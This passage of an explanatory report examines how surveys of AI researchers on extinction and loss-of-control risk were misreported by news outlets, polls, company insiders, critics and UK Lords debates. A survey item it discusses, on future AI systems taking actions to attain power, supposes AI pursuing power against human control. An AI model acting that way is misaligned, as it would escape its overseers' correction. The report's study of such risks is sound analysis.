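Several reporters then credited the survey to Stanford. In *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, published in Fortune, Bove (2023) referred to researchers "surveyed by Stanford" and once to "the Stanford researchers surveyed". Michael's team came from the University of Washington, New York University and Johns Hopkins University, not Stanford. Bove also described natural language processing as the branch of computer science "concerned with developing A.I.", though it is only one specialty within AI. He did report that an overwhelming majority expected the technology's net impact to be positive.

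Other outlets described the respondents even more broadly. In a May article about a former OpenAI safety researcher, Fortune (2023) credited the same figures to "A.I. and computer science researchers" in a Stanford survey, without mentioning language research. Gizmodo's *AI Could "Cause Global Disaster" on Par with Nuclear War* described a survey of AI researchers "all over the world", although only 8% of respondents were in Asia and the Pacific. The headline of Reich's Jerusalem Post article, *1/3rd of scientists fear AI decisions could spark nuclear-level disaster*, referred to scientists in general, which would include biologists and astronomers.

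Futurism also said Stanford had conducted the survey and called it a glimpse into the "collective mind of the AI industry". Only 22% of the respondents worked in industry, and 73% were academics. But Futurism was unusual in telling readers that the question covered only decisions made by AI, not people's misuse of it.

Fox News also changed the statement itself, replacing "plausible" with "possible". This makes agreeing seem less significant, since people will grant that almost anything is possible. The text of the story, *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Koberg, 2023), was otherwise better than its headline. It credited researchers from three universities and pointed out that more respondents had disagreed than agreed.

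Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe*, which presents material from the company Atlas VPN, makes the same substitution. But it opens by claiming that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI *will* cause such a catastrophe this century, so it both weakens and greatly exaggerates the same answer within a few paragraphs.

| Source | Whose opinion | What they are supposed to think |
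|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Active NLP authors | It is "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe |
| Stanford HAI | NLP researchers | AI decisions "could cause" it |
| Bove, headline | "A third of researchers" | AI "could lead to" it |
| Reich, headline | "1/3rd of scientists" | They "fear" AI decisions "could spark" it |
| Koberg, headline | "Researchers" | They "predict" AI "could lead to" it |
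| Electronic Specifier | "Credible AI experts" | AI "will cause" it |

The 36% may also understate concern. Some respondents told the team that the comparison to all-out nuclear war was too strong, and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected to the idea that AI makes "decisions", since people choose how to train and use it. Michael and colleagues conclude that more than 36% of respondents are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. Their conclusion is reasonable for negative impacts in general, but it doesn't mean that more than 36% find a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible.

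### The public

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI destroying humanity. No news story seems to have credited these results to AI experts, although some have placed them next to experts' warnings.

The first widely reported figure was 61%, the share of Americans who believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* reported that 22% disagreed and 17% were not sure. More than two thirds of Americans in the same poll were concerned about AI's negative effects, a much broader worry. TechSpot merged the two results and wrote that "over two-thirds (61%)" saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, although 61% is less than two thirds.

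The highest figure is 73%, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University in September 2026 that they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

A poll that asked about likelihood had a far lower result. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain described a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The wording probably explains most of the gap between 27% and 73%, since people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, though opinion may also have shifted over the summer.

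Jain's headline figure of 25% is the share of voters who called extinction likely but did not list AI among their two most important issues. "Could" understates how likely these voters considered extinction, and "don't care" is too strong because voters may care about issues outside their top two.

For the same reason, comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with the 47% of AI authors who gave at least a 10% chance in 2023 does not show that the public is more worried than the experts. An author who gave a 3% chance might also be concerned. The voters who called extinction "likely" are a better match for researchers who gave a chance of 50% or more. In Grace's 2022 survey, 9% of respondents gave the worst long-run outcome a chance that high. This suggests that the public is more pessimistic, but the two surveys were four years apart and "likely" has no fixed meaning.

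Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) shows how the public and the experts can share a story without confusion. It covered a poll for Politico of 2,064 American adults, held from September 13 to 15. Seventeen percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The story mentioned recent warnings by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it named Americans as the source of every percentage. (The three shares add up to 63%, which it rounded generously to "about two-thirds".)

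Public opinion can also change more in one political group than in another. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the shares were 61% and 44%. An old poll of the public can therefore mislead as much as an old survey of researchers, especially about one political group.

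### The people building AI

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Fortune (2026) quoted his reply as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade".

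Hubinger used "we" when he attributed to a group the belief that AI *could* kill everyone, but "I" when he gave a number, which was only his own. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, likewise wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction", and that more senior employees were more concerned. He said he was posting in a personal capacity.

These posts are useful evidence about what people say inside the companies, and Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are not based on a count. People tend to hear most from colleagues who share their interests, so a researcher who leads work on preventing AI disasters is likely to know many others who worry about them.

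Some headlines reported only what one person had said. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* credited the estimate to a single researcher and kept the words "over" and "within next decade". Forlini's (2026) headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, also credited the claim to one person, though Coxon had written about what many people believed.

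Other stories attributed a small group's statements to a larger one. One Axios explainer opened by saying that "AI researchers shook the world" when they acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, but the researchers were a few employees of one company. Most of Grace's respondents had already given nonzero chances years earlier, though without that deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

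The Scripps News headline *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) accurately attributes the warning to "some" researchers. The summary beneath it credits "people in the artificial intelligence industry", so readers can't tell whether it means a few people or most of the industry.

Reporters also mixed up Hubinger and Coxon. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former Anthropic employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon. In a PBS interview, host Geoff Bennett cited a "roughly 10 percent chance" that AI could end humanity and seemed to credit it to Coxon. The estimate was Hubinger's, and it was more than 10%.

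The two men also gave different deadlines. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon did write that, but Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, to 2036.

Gaydio, a British radio station, was one of the few outlets to include Hubinger's remark that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about future systems that could build smarter versions of themselves. Readers who don't see that remark may take the 10% as a judgment about the chatbots they already use.

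There is no clear sign that any outlet checked Coxon's claim against a survey that week. Neither of the two Axios explainers cites one, and neither does Forlini. Axios listed the estimates of well-known individuals, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's view that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Such a list shows that opinions span both extremes, but not how many people are near each end. It also overrepresents people who are famous for their views on the subject, so a researcher who thinks the chance is 3% and never posts about it will not appear.

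Forlini criticized Coxon for offering no proof, and wanted emails or specific examples of companies ignoring warning signs. It is fair to ask for such evidence to support the accusation that the companies are acting irresponsibly. But a claim about what "the people building AI" believe is different, and a survey of employees could test it.

The surveys of AI authors can only partly test the claim, because they cover people who publish papers, wherever they work. They put a rough limit on how many researchers would have agreed with Hubinger in 2023. On the hundred-year version of the question, 41% gave at least a 10% chance, so at most 41% could consistently have given more than 10% for the next decade. The real share was probably much lower, since Hubinger's estimate was also narrower, covering the death of all humans but not disempowerment. Many researchers may have changed their minds since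 then.

### The 1,171 signatures

Two months before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement gives no probability and does not mention extinction.

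The statement doesn't say how many people the AI companies employed, so the number of signatures alone doesn't show what share of employees signed. The signatories would be about 12% of the staff if the companies had 10,000 employees between them, and about 1% if they had 100,000.

Even with the right total, the result would not be the share of employees who agree, because a statement collects only the names of people who agree, while a survey also records disagreement. An employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, worried about what a manager would think, or shared the fear but opposed government involvement. Treating all of these people as unconcerned would be the same kind of mistake as the one behind Sundin's 4% response rate. Leaving them out would be just as wrong, because only signers would be counted and the share would always be 100%.

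The signatories also had different reasons for signing. In the comments published with the statement, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination". Laura Weidinger of Google objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down "to survive". Only Gao's comment is plainly about survival, so a headline describing all 1,171 signatories as predicting extinction would misrepresent Schulman and Weidinger.

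A list of names can still disprove a claim that nobody at the AI companies is worried. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed this one, so a writer can accurately report that some of the most senior people building AI see a real risk of losing control of it.

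## What do skeptics say against the surveys, and are they right?

Some critics object to Grace's surveys themselves, not just to how people quote them. They say people who already fear AI fund the surveys, the questions lean toward catastrophe, Grace's team left out researchers who study AI's present harms, and nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of human extinction. The last complaint is the most serious, and it also counts against surveys with reassuring results.

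### Who pays

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist, made the case against AI Impacts' funding in a 2023 article for Techdirt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was the group's fiscal sponsor and handled money earmarked for it. Open Philanthropy, Effective Altruism Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported the group. Weiss-Blatt connected these backers with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund, tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, pledged up to $250,000 to rerun the 2016 survey, but the exchange went bankrupt and the money never came.

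She also quoted Grace's own opinion that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". She compared AI Impacts studying AI safety to the anti-vaccine activist Robert F. Kennedy Jr. studying vaccine safety.

Grace and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded their paper, and nobody disputes this. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to the respondents. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

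This is a good answer to the suspicion that funders bought a result, but Weiss-Blatt's main charge was that the researchers think like their funders. Researchers who already agree with their funders need no pressure, and they may find money easily because the funders like the project. But the comparison with Kennedy doesn't fit, because Grace's team was counting other people's answers. The team's opinions could affect which questions it asks, how it words them and which results it promotes. The January 2024 press release, whose headline was only about "human extinction", is a fair example of the last risk.

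Outsiders can check much of the rest, since the team posted the questions and the anonymized answers online. Weiss-Blatt used the 2022 data herself. The paper also includes results that an alarmist would have reason to leave out. In 2023, 55% of the respondents asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

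A 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues review, provides a rough outside check on the respondents' general mood. Of the professors, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. The optimistic share is close to the 68% of Grace's respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The poll doesn't confirm the extinction figures, because the professors' answers can't be converted into probabilities of extinction.

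One of Weiss-Blatt's criticisms no longer holds. She wrote that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2022 and 2023 results in 2025, and had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey when she wrote.

### Questions from a "doomer" perspective

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

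Dietterich is right about the long-run impact question and a few questions on how fast technology would advance after such machines arrived. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment don't include that assumption, and they produced the higher numbers. If Grace's team had dropped the question his objection fits best, the remaining results would have looked more alarming.

"Almost any result" is also too strong. If most respondents had answered 0%, as a quarter did on the long-run question in 2022, the survey would have supported people who consider the risk imaginary. Dietterich's argument is stronger for small numbers above zero. A median of 1% would probably have made headlines too, because a 1% chance that everyone dies is still frightening.

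The order of the questions could also matter, since someone who has just read about extinction may answer the next question more gloomily. Grace points out that half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Her team also asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to learn how they understood the wording. These are sensible precautions, but a respondent may still suppose that nobody would ask for the chance of extinction if it were negligible.

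Dietterich's refusal is weak evidence of non-response bias. He is a senior researcher who declined to take part because of his opinion of the questions, and losing respondents for that reason would make the results too gloomy. One refusal can't show how common that was.

Tim van Erven complains that the questions specify no mechanism for extinction, and he is largely right. The loss-of-control version gives a cause only in the broadest terms, and the other two give none beyond AI advances. Weiss-Blatt likewise called "disempowerment of the human species" vague and noted that the 2022 questions set no deadline. A later version added a hundred-year deadline.

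Leaving out the mechanism is reasonable if a survey is meant to measure the total risk. The chance that AI destroys humanity by any route is at least as high as the chance that it does so with an engineered virus, and a list of routes would miss those that nobody has thought of. But leaving it out also means nobody knows what the respondents were picturing.

One result suggests that many respondents weren't relying on the best-known argument, that AI systems become dangerous because they seek power. In 2023 the team asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. This is compatible with a 5% chance of catastrophe, but it gives van Erven some support, because readers can't assume that the people who answered 5% or 10% had power-seeking in mind.

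Van Erven also called such speculation a "smokescreen" that hides urgent present problems. Grace answered that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Her respondents do seem able to worry about both, since 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But a survey of researchers can't settle whether talk of extinction crowds other problems out of newspapers and parliaments.

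### The missing ethics conferences

Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that even the 2023 survey's longer list of venues left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. She is right, and the omission probably pushed the figures up a little. In its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) describes the community around these conferences as more concerned with immediate harms and says some members are averse to speculating about the future.

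The effect depends on how many respondents the extra conferences would have added. If they had supplied one respondent in twenty, and none of them had answered 10% or more, the share at or above 10% on the general version would have fallen from 47% to about 45%. For that share to fall below 40% on the same assumption, the extra conferences would have had to supply more than one respondent in seven.

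Mitchell's objection matters more as a point about expertise. Someone who publishes at NeurIPS may know a lot about training a model but very little about how companies, armies or regulators would behave once it was in use. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack expertise in the "non-technical factors" that influence how AI develops. Adding ethics researchers would have brought in some of that knowledge, whether or not it changed the percentages.

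### Answers a million times lower

Grace and colleagues themselves cite the finding that most undermines the surveys' exact percentages. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates who were not AI specialists to estimate the existential risk from AI. For some estimates, the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". These estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given in the ordinary way. A millionfold drop would turn a 5% chance into 1 in 20 million.

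If AI researchers are as easily swayed, "5%" may say more about the answer box than about their beliefs. Grace gives several reasons in her FAQ to doubt this:

- Someone whose real guess was one in a million, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. It is hard to see how they would get to 5.
- Many respondents gave answers well above 10%. If "5%" secretly meant almost nothing, it would be strange for "20%" or "50%" to mean what it says, and just as strange for there to be many high estimates and hardly any near 5%.
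- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and the lower answers are not necessarily the more reliable ones.
- People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. She would expect the opposite if careful thought about rare events made the risk look tiny.

The first two replies are strong answers to the idea that respondents were rounding up a minuscule number. They are weaker answers to the possibility that many people have no settled number and take their cue from the question. A percentage box suggests answers between 0 and 100, while mentioning a lightning strike suggests answers in the hundreds of thousands. The fourth reply also has a weakness, because people who already take the risk seriously are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

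Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' training with numbers may make them harder to sway than other graduates. That is plausible, and the team could easily test it by giving a random part of its next sample the lightning example and the "1 in X" format. Until then, comparisons between years are safer to rely on than the percentages themselves.

### Can a guess inform policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would discard the numbers even if the wording made no difference. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

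The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of other drivers in the same city. But there are no earlier cases of AI destroying a species like ours, and the industrial revolution and animal extinctions are too different to help. A second way is to calculate the risk from a trusted model. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

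That leaves personal judgment, which people may reasonably trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of ordinary forecasts can't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports that probability, but G never reports less than 1%. They ask how long it would take anyone to notice that F is the better forecaster.

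If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. If G's minimum is ε, the average gap between their scores is roughly ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two common ways of scoring forecasts. Luck also affects the average scores, and its effect shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts. The gap therefore becomes visible only when N is around 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score or 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, that means a hundred million forecasts or a trillion, respectively.

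The argument is strongest for estimates near 1%. If G's minimum were 10%, the same formula would give about ten thousand forecasts under the logarithmic score, which is a lot but no longer absurd. Grace's team could also score its respondents' forecasts of milestones that AI has reached since 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that skill at predicting those milestones may not carry over to predicting extinction.

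The skeptics' best evidence comes from Karger's 2022 forecasting tournament, where specialists spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events. Narayanan and Kapoor say the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

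Averaging does not solve this. Weiss-Blatt quotes Grace saying on a podcast that noisy answers can still be good evidence "if you kind of average them all together". This is true when the errors point in different directions and cancel out, but an average keeps any error that most people share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers share such an error, because believing that AI will change the world is a reason to enter the field. Researchers could also underestimate the risk, since people seldom like to think that their life's work is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might do this, but set it aside because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom carry the burden of proof.

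Grace partly agrees with the skeptics. She calls the answers "rough estimates" and says it is often better to respond with dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers. Dietterich, who doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, likewise wants funding for research to assess each risk and benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that simply surveying researchers and presenting aggregate numbers "is misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers". Grace replies that every policy already rests on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. A reader made a similar point in a comment under the essay, noting that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that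 risk.

Grace's other reply is stronger. People have often assumed that nobody in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can test that even if its forecasts are worthless. The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, passed on a similar claim from his colleague Chris Manning, that the AI community has "a large, quiet majority" that does not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd". Ng cited no survey. Grace's results fit part of the claim, since few of her respondents had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines. But 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the quiet majority, if there is one, isn't sure the risk is negligible.

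Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should put 5% into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate. Officials can still use the survey to learn what researchers think and how much they disagree, as long as they don't treat either as a measurement of the danger.

### The "dead end" survey

In March 2025, a survey with a more skeptical result made news. *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) explains that Francesca Rossi, the outgoing president of AAAI, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who wrote a report on 17 topics, drawing on answers from 475 people. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, 76% called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

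The headlines went further. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Landymore kept the broader wording in the text of his Futurism article, but its headline also had most researchers calling the industry's investments a dead end. Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, wrote in the headline that 76% considered AGI an "unrealistic goal", but mentioned existing methods only in the body of the article. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more good idea could be among the 76% and still expect it within ten years.

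Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* credited the finding to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers. The panel had 24 members, and the hundreds were people who filled in the survey.

The AAAI survey's respondents are a less certain guide to the field than Grace's. AAAI wanted the opinion of its entire community. According to the introduction to its report, about 20% of respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 53% were in North America. The introduction doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

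AAAI's respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. Alan Mackworth, who led the chapter on embodied AI, warned readers that its respondents were "self-selected". People interested in a topic could therefore be overrepresented among those who answered questions about it. Sundin and others mistakenly saw this flaw in Grace's survey, which assigned questions at random.

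News reports that gave the figure as 76% of 475 people therefore probably overstated how many people it was based on. If the share who chose the AGI questions was between the shares for embodied AI and reasoning, the 76% describes the views of roughly 150 to 260 people.

Live Science made a clearer mistake with another result, reporting that 79% of the survey's respondents said perceptions of AI don't match reality. Only 36% of respondents chose to answer the questions on that topic, according to the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. That is about 171 people, and 79% of them is about 135, or 28% of everyone who took the survey.

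Two critics of Grace's surveys, Dietterich and Michael Wooldridge, were on the AAAI panel. Wooldridge had recommended the article with the mistaken 4% response rate. There is no clear sign that either promoted the 76%, and Dietterich told Live Science he expected some companies working on generative AI to be "wildly successful". But his objection to Grace's survey, that typing 5% is not a careful analysis, also applies to ticking "unlikely".

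One good reason to give the AAAI answers more weight is that AI researchers work with current methods every day, so they can judge the limits of those methods better than the fate of humanity. Their judgment can still go out of date. Live Science described new models as stagnating the year before Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't refute the 76%, because it isn't AGI and today's models are not simply larger versions of the old ones, but it is a reason not to quote the figure as researchers' current opinion.

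### Excitement and greatest worries

Two other surveys with reassuring headlines measured something different from the chance of extinction.

| Survey | People who answered | What the best-known figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | The chance of extinction or something as bad |
| AAAI | 475 people, who chose their topics | Whether scaling current methods will produce AGI |
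| Pew Research Center | 1,013 AI experts in the United States | Excitement or concern about AI in daily life |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | More than 4,000 researchers | The one thing about AI that worries each person most |

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of AI experts and the American public for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. eWeek reported that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

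Pew's sample of the public is more reliable than its sample of experts. Pew recruited its public panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so those results can represent American adults in general. Pew states that the expert results represent only the experts who responded, a caveat that a headline about what "AI experts" think leaves out.

The 47% doesn't contradict Grace's figures either, because almost half of the optimists in her 2023 survey also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

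The University College London survey, in which 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, had a 4% response rate. Grace describes other weaknesses in her FAQ for AI Impacts. She says the team selected the population without a transparent rule and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys, and she found no report of efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. But Grace has an interest in the comparison because the survey competes with hers, and excluding answers can be good practice if they came from people outside the field.

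The London team's low response rate is a poor reason to doubt that few researchers worry most about existential risk. If researchers with that worry were only half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 6%, which is still small. An equally strong bias in the other direction would lower the 47% on Grace's general version to 31%, so even a better response rate leaves real doubt about whether nearly half of researchers see a 10% chance of existential catastrophe.

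## How have hearings, bills and official reports used the figures?

In Britain, a member of the House of Lords quoted the 10% figure in support of a moratorium on superintelligent AI. British politicians and officials have also used surveys of AI researchers to argue that nearer dangers matter more, while government scientists and a Lords committee used them mainly for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In the United States, the people behind several bills and legislative analyses have relied more on open letters, famous names and a poll of voters. There is no evidence that a survey figure changed any of these decisions.

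### A "majority" of researchers

On January 29, 2026, the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, debated whether the government should seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who favored a moratorium, said that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers "a majority" gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence could cause "an outcome as bad as human extinction" (Hansard 2026, the official record).

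The 2022 results support "majority" at most for the loss-of-control version of the question. At least half of the people who answered that version gave 10% or more. Just one more person than that minimum would make a majority, so a majority is likely but not certain.

Strasburger gave neither the number of respondents nor the response rate. His phrase "as bad as" fairly summarizes the disempowerment clause and is better than "extinction" in Tegmark's essay. But he didn't mention loss of control as the cause, and none of the survey's questions about extinction mention superintelligence. He could have cited the 2023 results, which had been public for two years. They showed a firmer majority on the loss-of-control question (51% of 661 people) but no majority on the other three questions.

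He then said that "reviews of expert reviews" suggest a 5% to 20% probability of existential catastrophe. He named no source, so his listeners couldn't tell whether these were medians, means or something else. The range roughly matches the averages in the 2022 survey, which ran from a median of 5% on the general version of the question to a mean of 20.5% on the loss-of-control version. His added comment that such numbers are "not even near zero" is reasonable for the averages, but a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave the worst long-run outcome a chance of exactly zero.

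The survey made Strasburger's speech sound more authoritative, but correcting the figure would hardly affect his argument. He also said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry, so it matters little whether 48% or 51% of researchers said 10%. A speaker in an earlier Lords debate, in November 2024, had similarly argued that people cannot simply hope to avoid a catastrophe this large "even if the probability is very low", and compared precautions to fire insurance on a house (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*).

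Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted a similar number but opposed a one-sided moratorium, because he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first. He said that "very serious and knowledgeable people" talk about risks of "10% or so", which he called pretty significant. He didn't mention a survey and may have been thinking of well-known individuals. He disagreed with Strasburger mainly over whether other countries would comply, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

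None of the other speakers cited a survey of researchers, though several cited lists of signatories. Baroness Foster mentioned 800 prominent figures who had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, and Lord Clement-Jones mentioned another call from more than 300. Clement-Jones said many experts think superintelligence could arrive within five to ten years, but Lord Patel said the timelines are long. Neither quoted Grace's surveys, which have far more questions about timing than about extinction.

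Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, described the range of opinion by citing four famous people, from Yann LeCun, who thinks superintelligence is a long way off, to Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks it is much closer. His account was more balanced than Strasburger's, but he did not say how many researchers agree with each of the four.

Nobody challenged the "majority" claim during the debate. Each speaker had about four minutes, which left little time to check one another's statistics. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, neither used nor disputed Strasburger's probability, and gave none of her own. She defended the government's approach of regulating most AI at the point of use and declined to speculate about new laws. Debates of this type end without a vote, so the figure had no immediate decision to influence.

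### What government scientists took from the surveys

Two years earlier, UK officials had handled the same 2022 survey more cautiously. The government published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* on October 25, 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Government Office for Science wrote the report after consulting more than 50 experts.

The officials cited Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys, along with several others, to show how uncertain the arrival of human-level AI is. According to their summary, the dates for a 50% likelihood in surveys from 2011 to 2022 ranged from 2040 to 2068. That range includes Grace's dates for machines doing every task (2061 and 2060) but not her much later dates for every occupation (2138 and 2164). Like most headline writers, the officials had therefore used only the earlier date from each of her surveys. They didn't give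 the number of respondents or the response rate for any survey.

The officials did warn that such surveys can suffer from "small sample size, poor survey design, and the potential for selection bias". For this they cited Melanie Mitchell's fact-check of the claim about half of AI researchers. Mitchell was writing about extinction, but the officials cited her in a passage about dates.

So the officials knew of both the 2022 survey and the best-known criticism of its extinction figure. They left the percentages out of their own passage on existential risk, writing that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat but that "many experts" considered the likelihood very low.

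It was reasonable to leave out a disputed number, but "many experts" is harder to check than a number. Among 50 people, "many" could mean 15 or 45. The officials could have supported their statement with the 2022 survey, in which 52% of respondents gave the worst long-run outcome less than a 10% chance. Ministers would then also have learned that the other 48% put the chance at 10% or more.

### How likely is "highly unlikely"?

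In the summary at the front of the same paper, the officials wrote that many experts see an existential threat as "highly unlikely". At the back, they printed a scale that British intelligence analysts use to give such phrases a fixed meaning. These are four of its seven steps:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

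On this scale, the reassuring sentence in the summary means that many experts see a 10% to 20% chance of an existential threat, the level of risk Strasburger quoted as a reason for a moratorium. The officials were reporting other people's opinions and probably used the phrase loosely. Even so, a researcher who answered 12% could accurately be described in one document as seeing at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and in another as considering it highly unlikely.

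City AM's article *No10* attributed the judgment "highly unlikely" to experts in the Government Office for Science, but the officials' paper was describing what many experts think. The headline credited the paper to the prime minister's office, although the officials had labeled it "Not a statement of government policy".

The wording caused more trouble just over three months later, when a House of Lords (2024) committee wrote in a report on large language models that some "surveys of industry respondents" predict a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, while others say such developments are unlikely. The committee didn't name the surveys, and its footnote cites the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit. A reader of the report therefore can't tell who answered the surveys or how many did.

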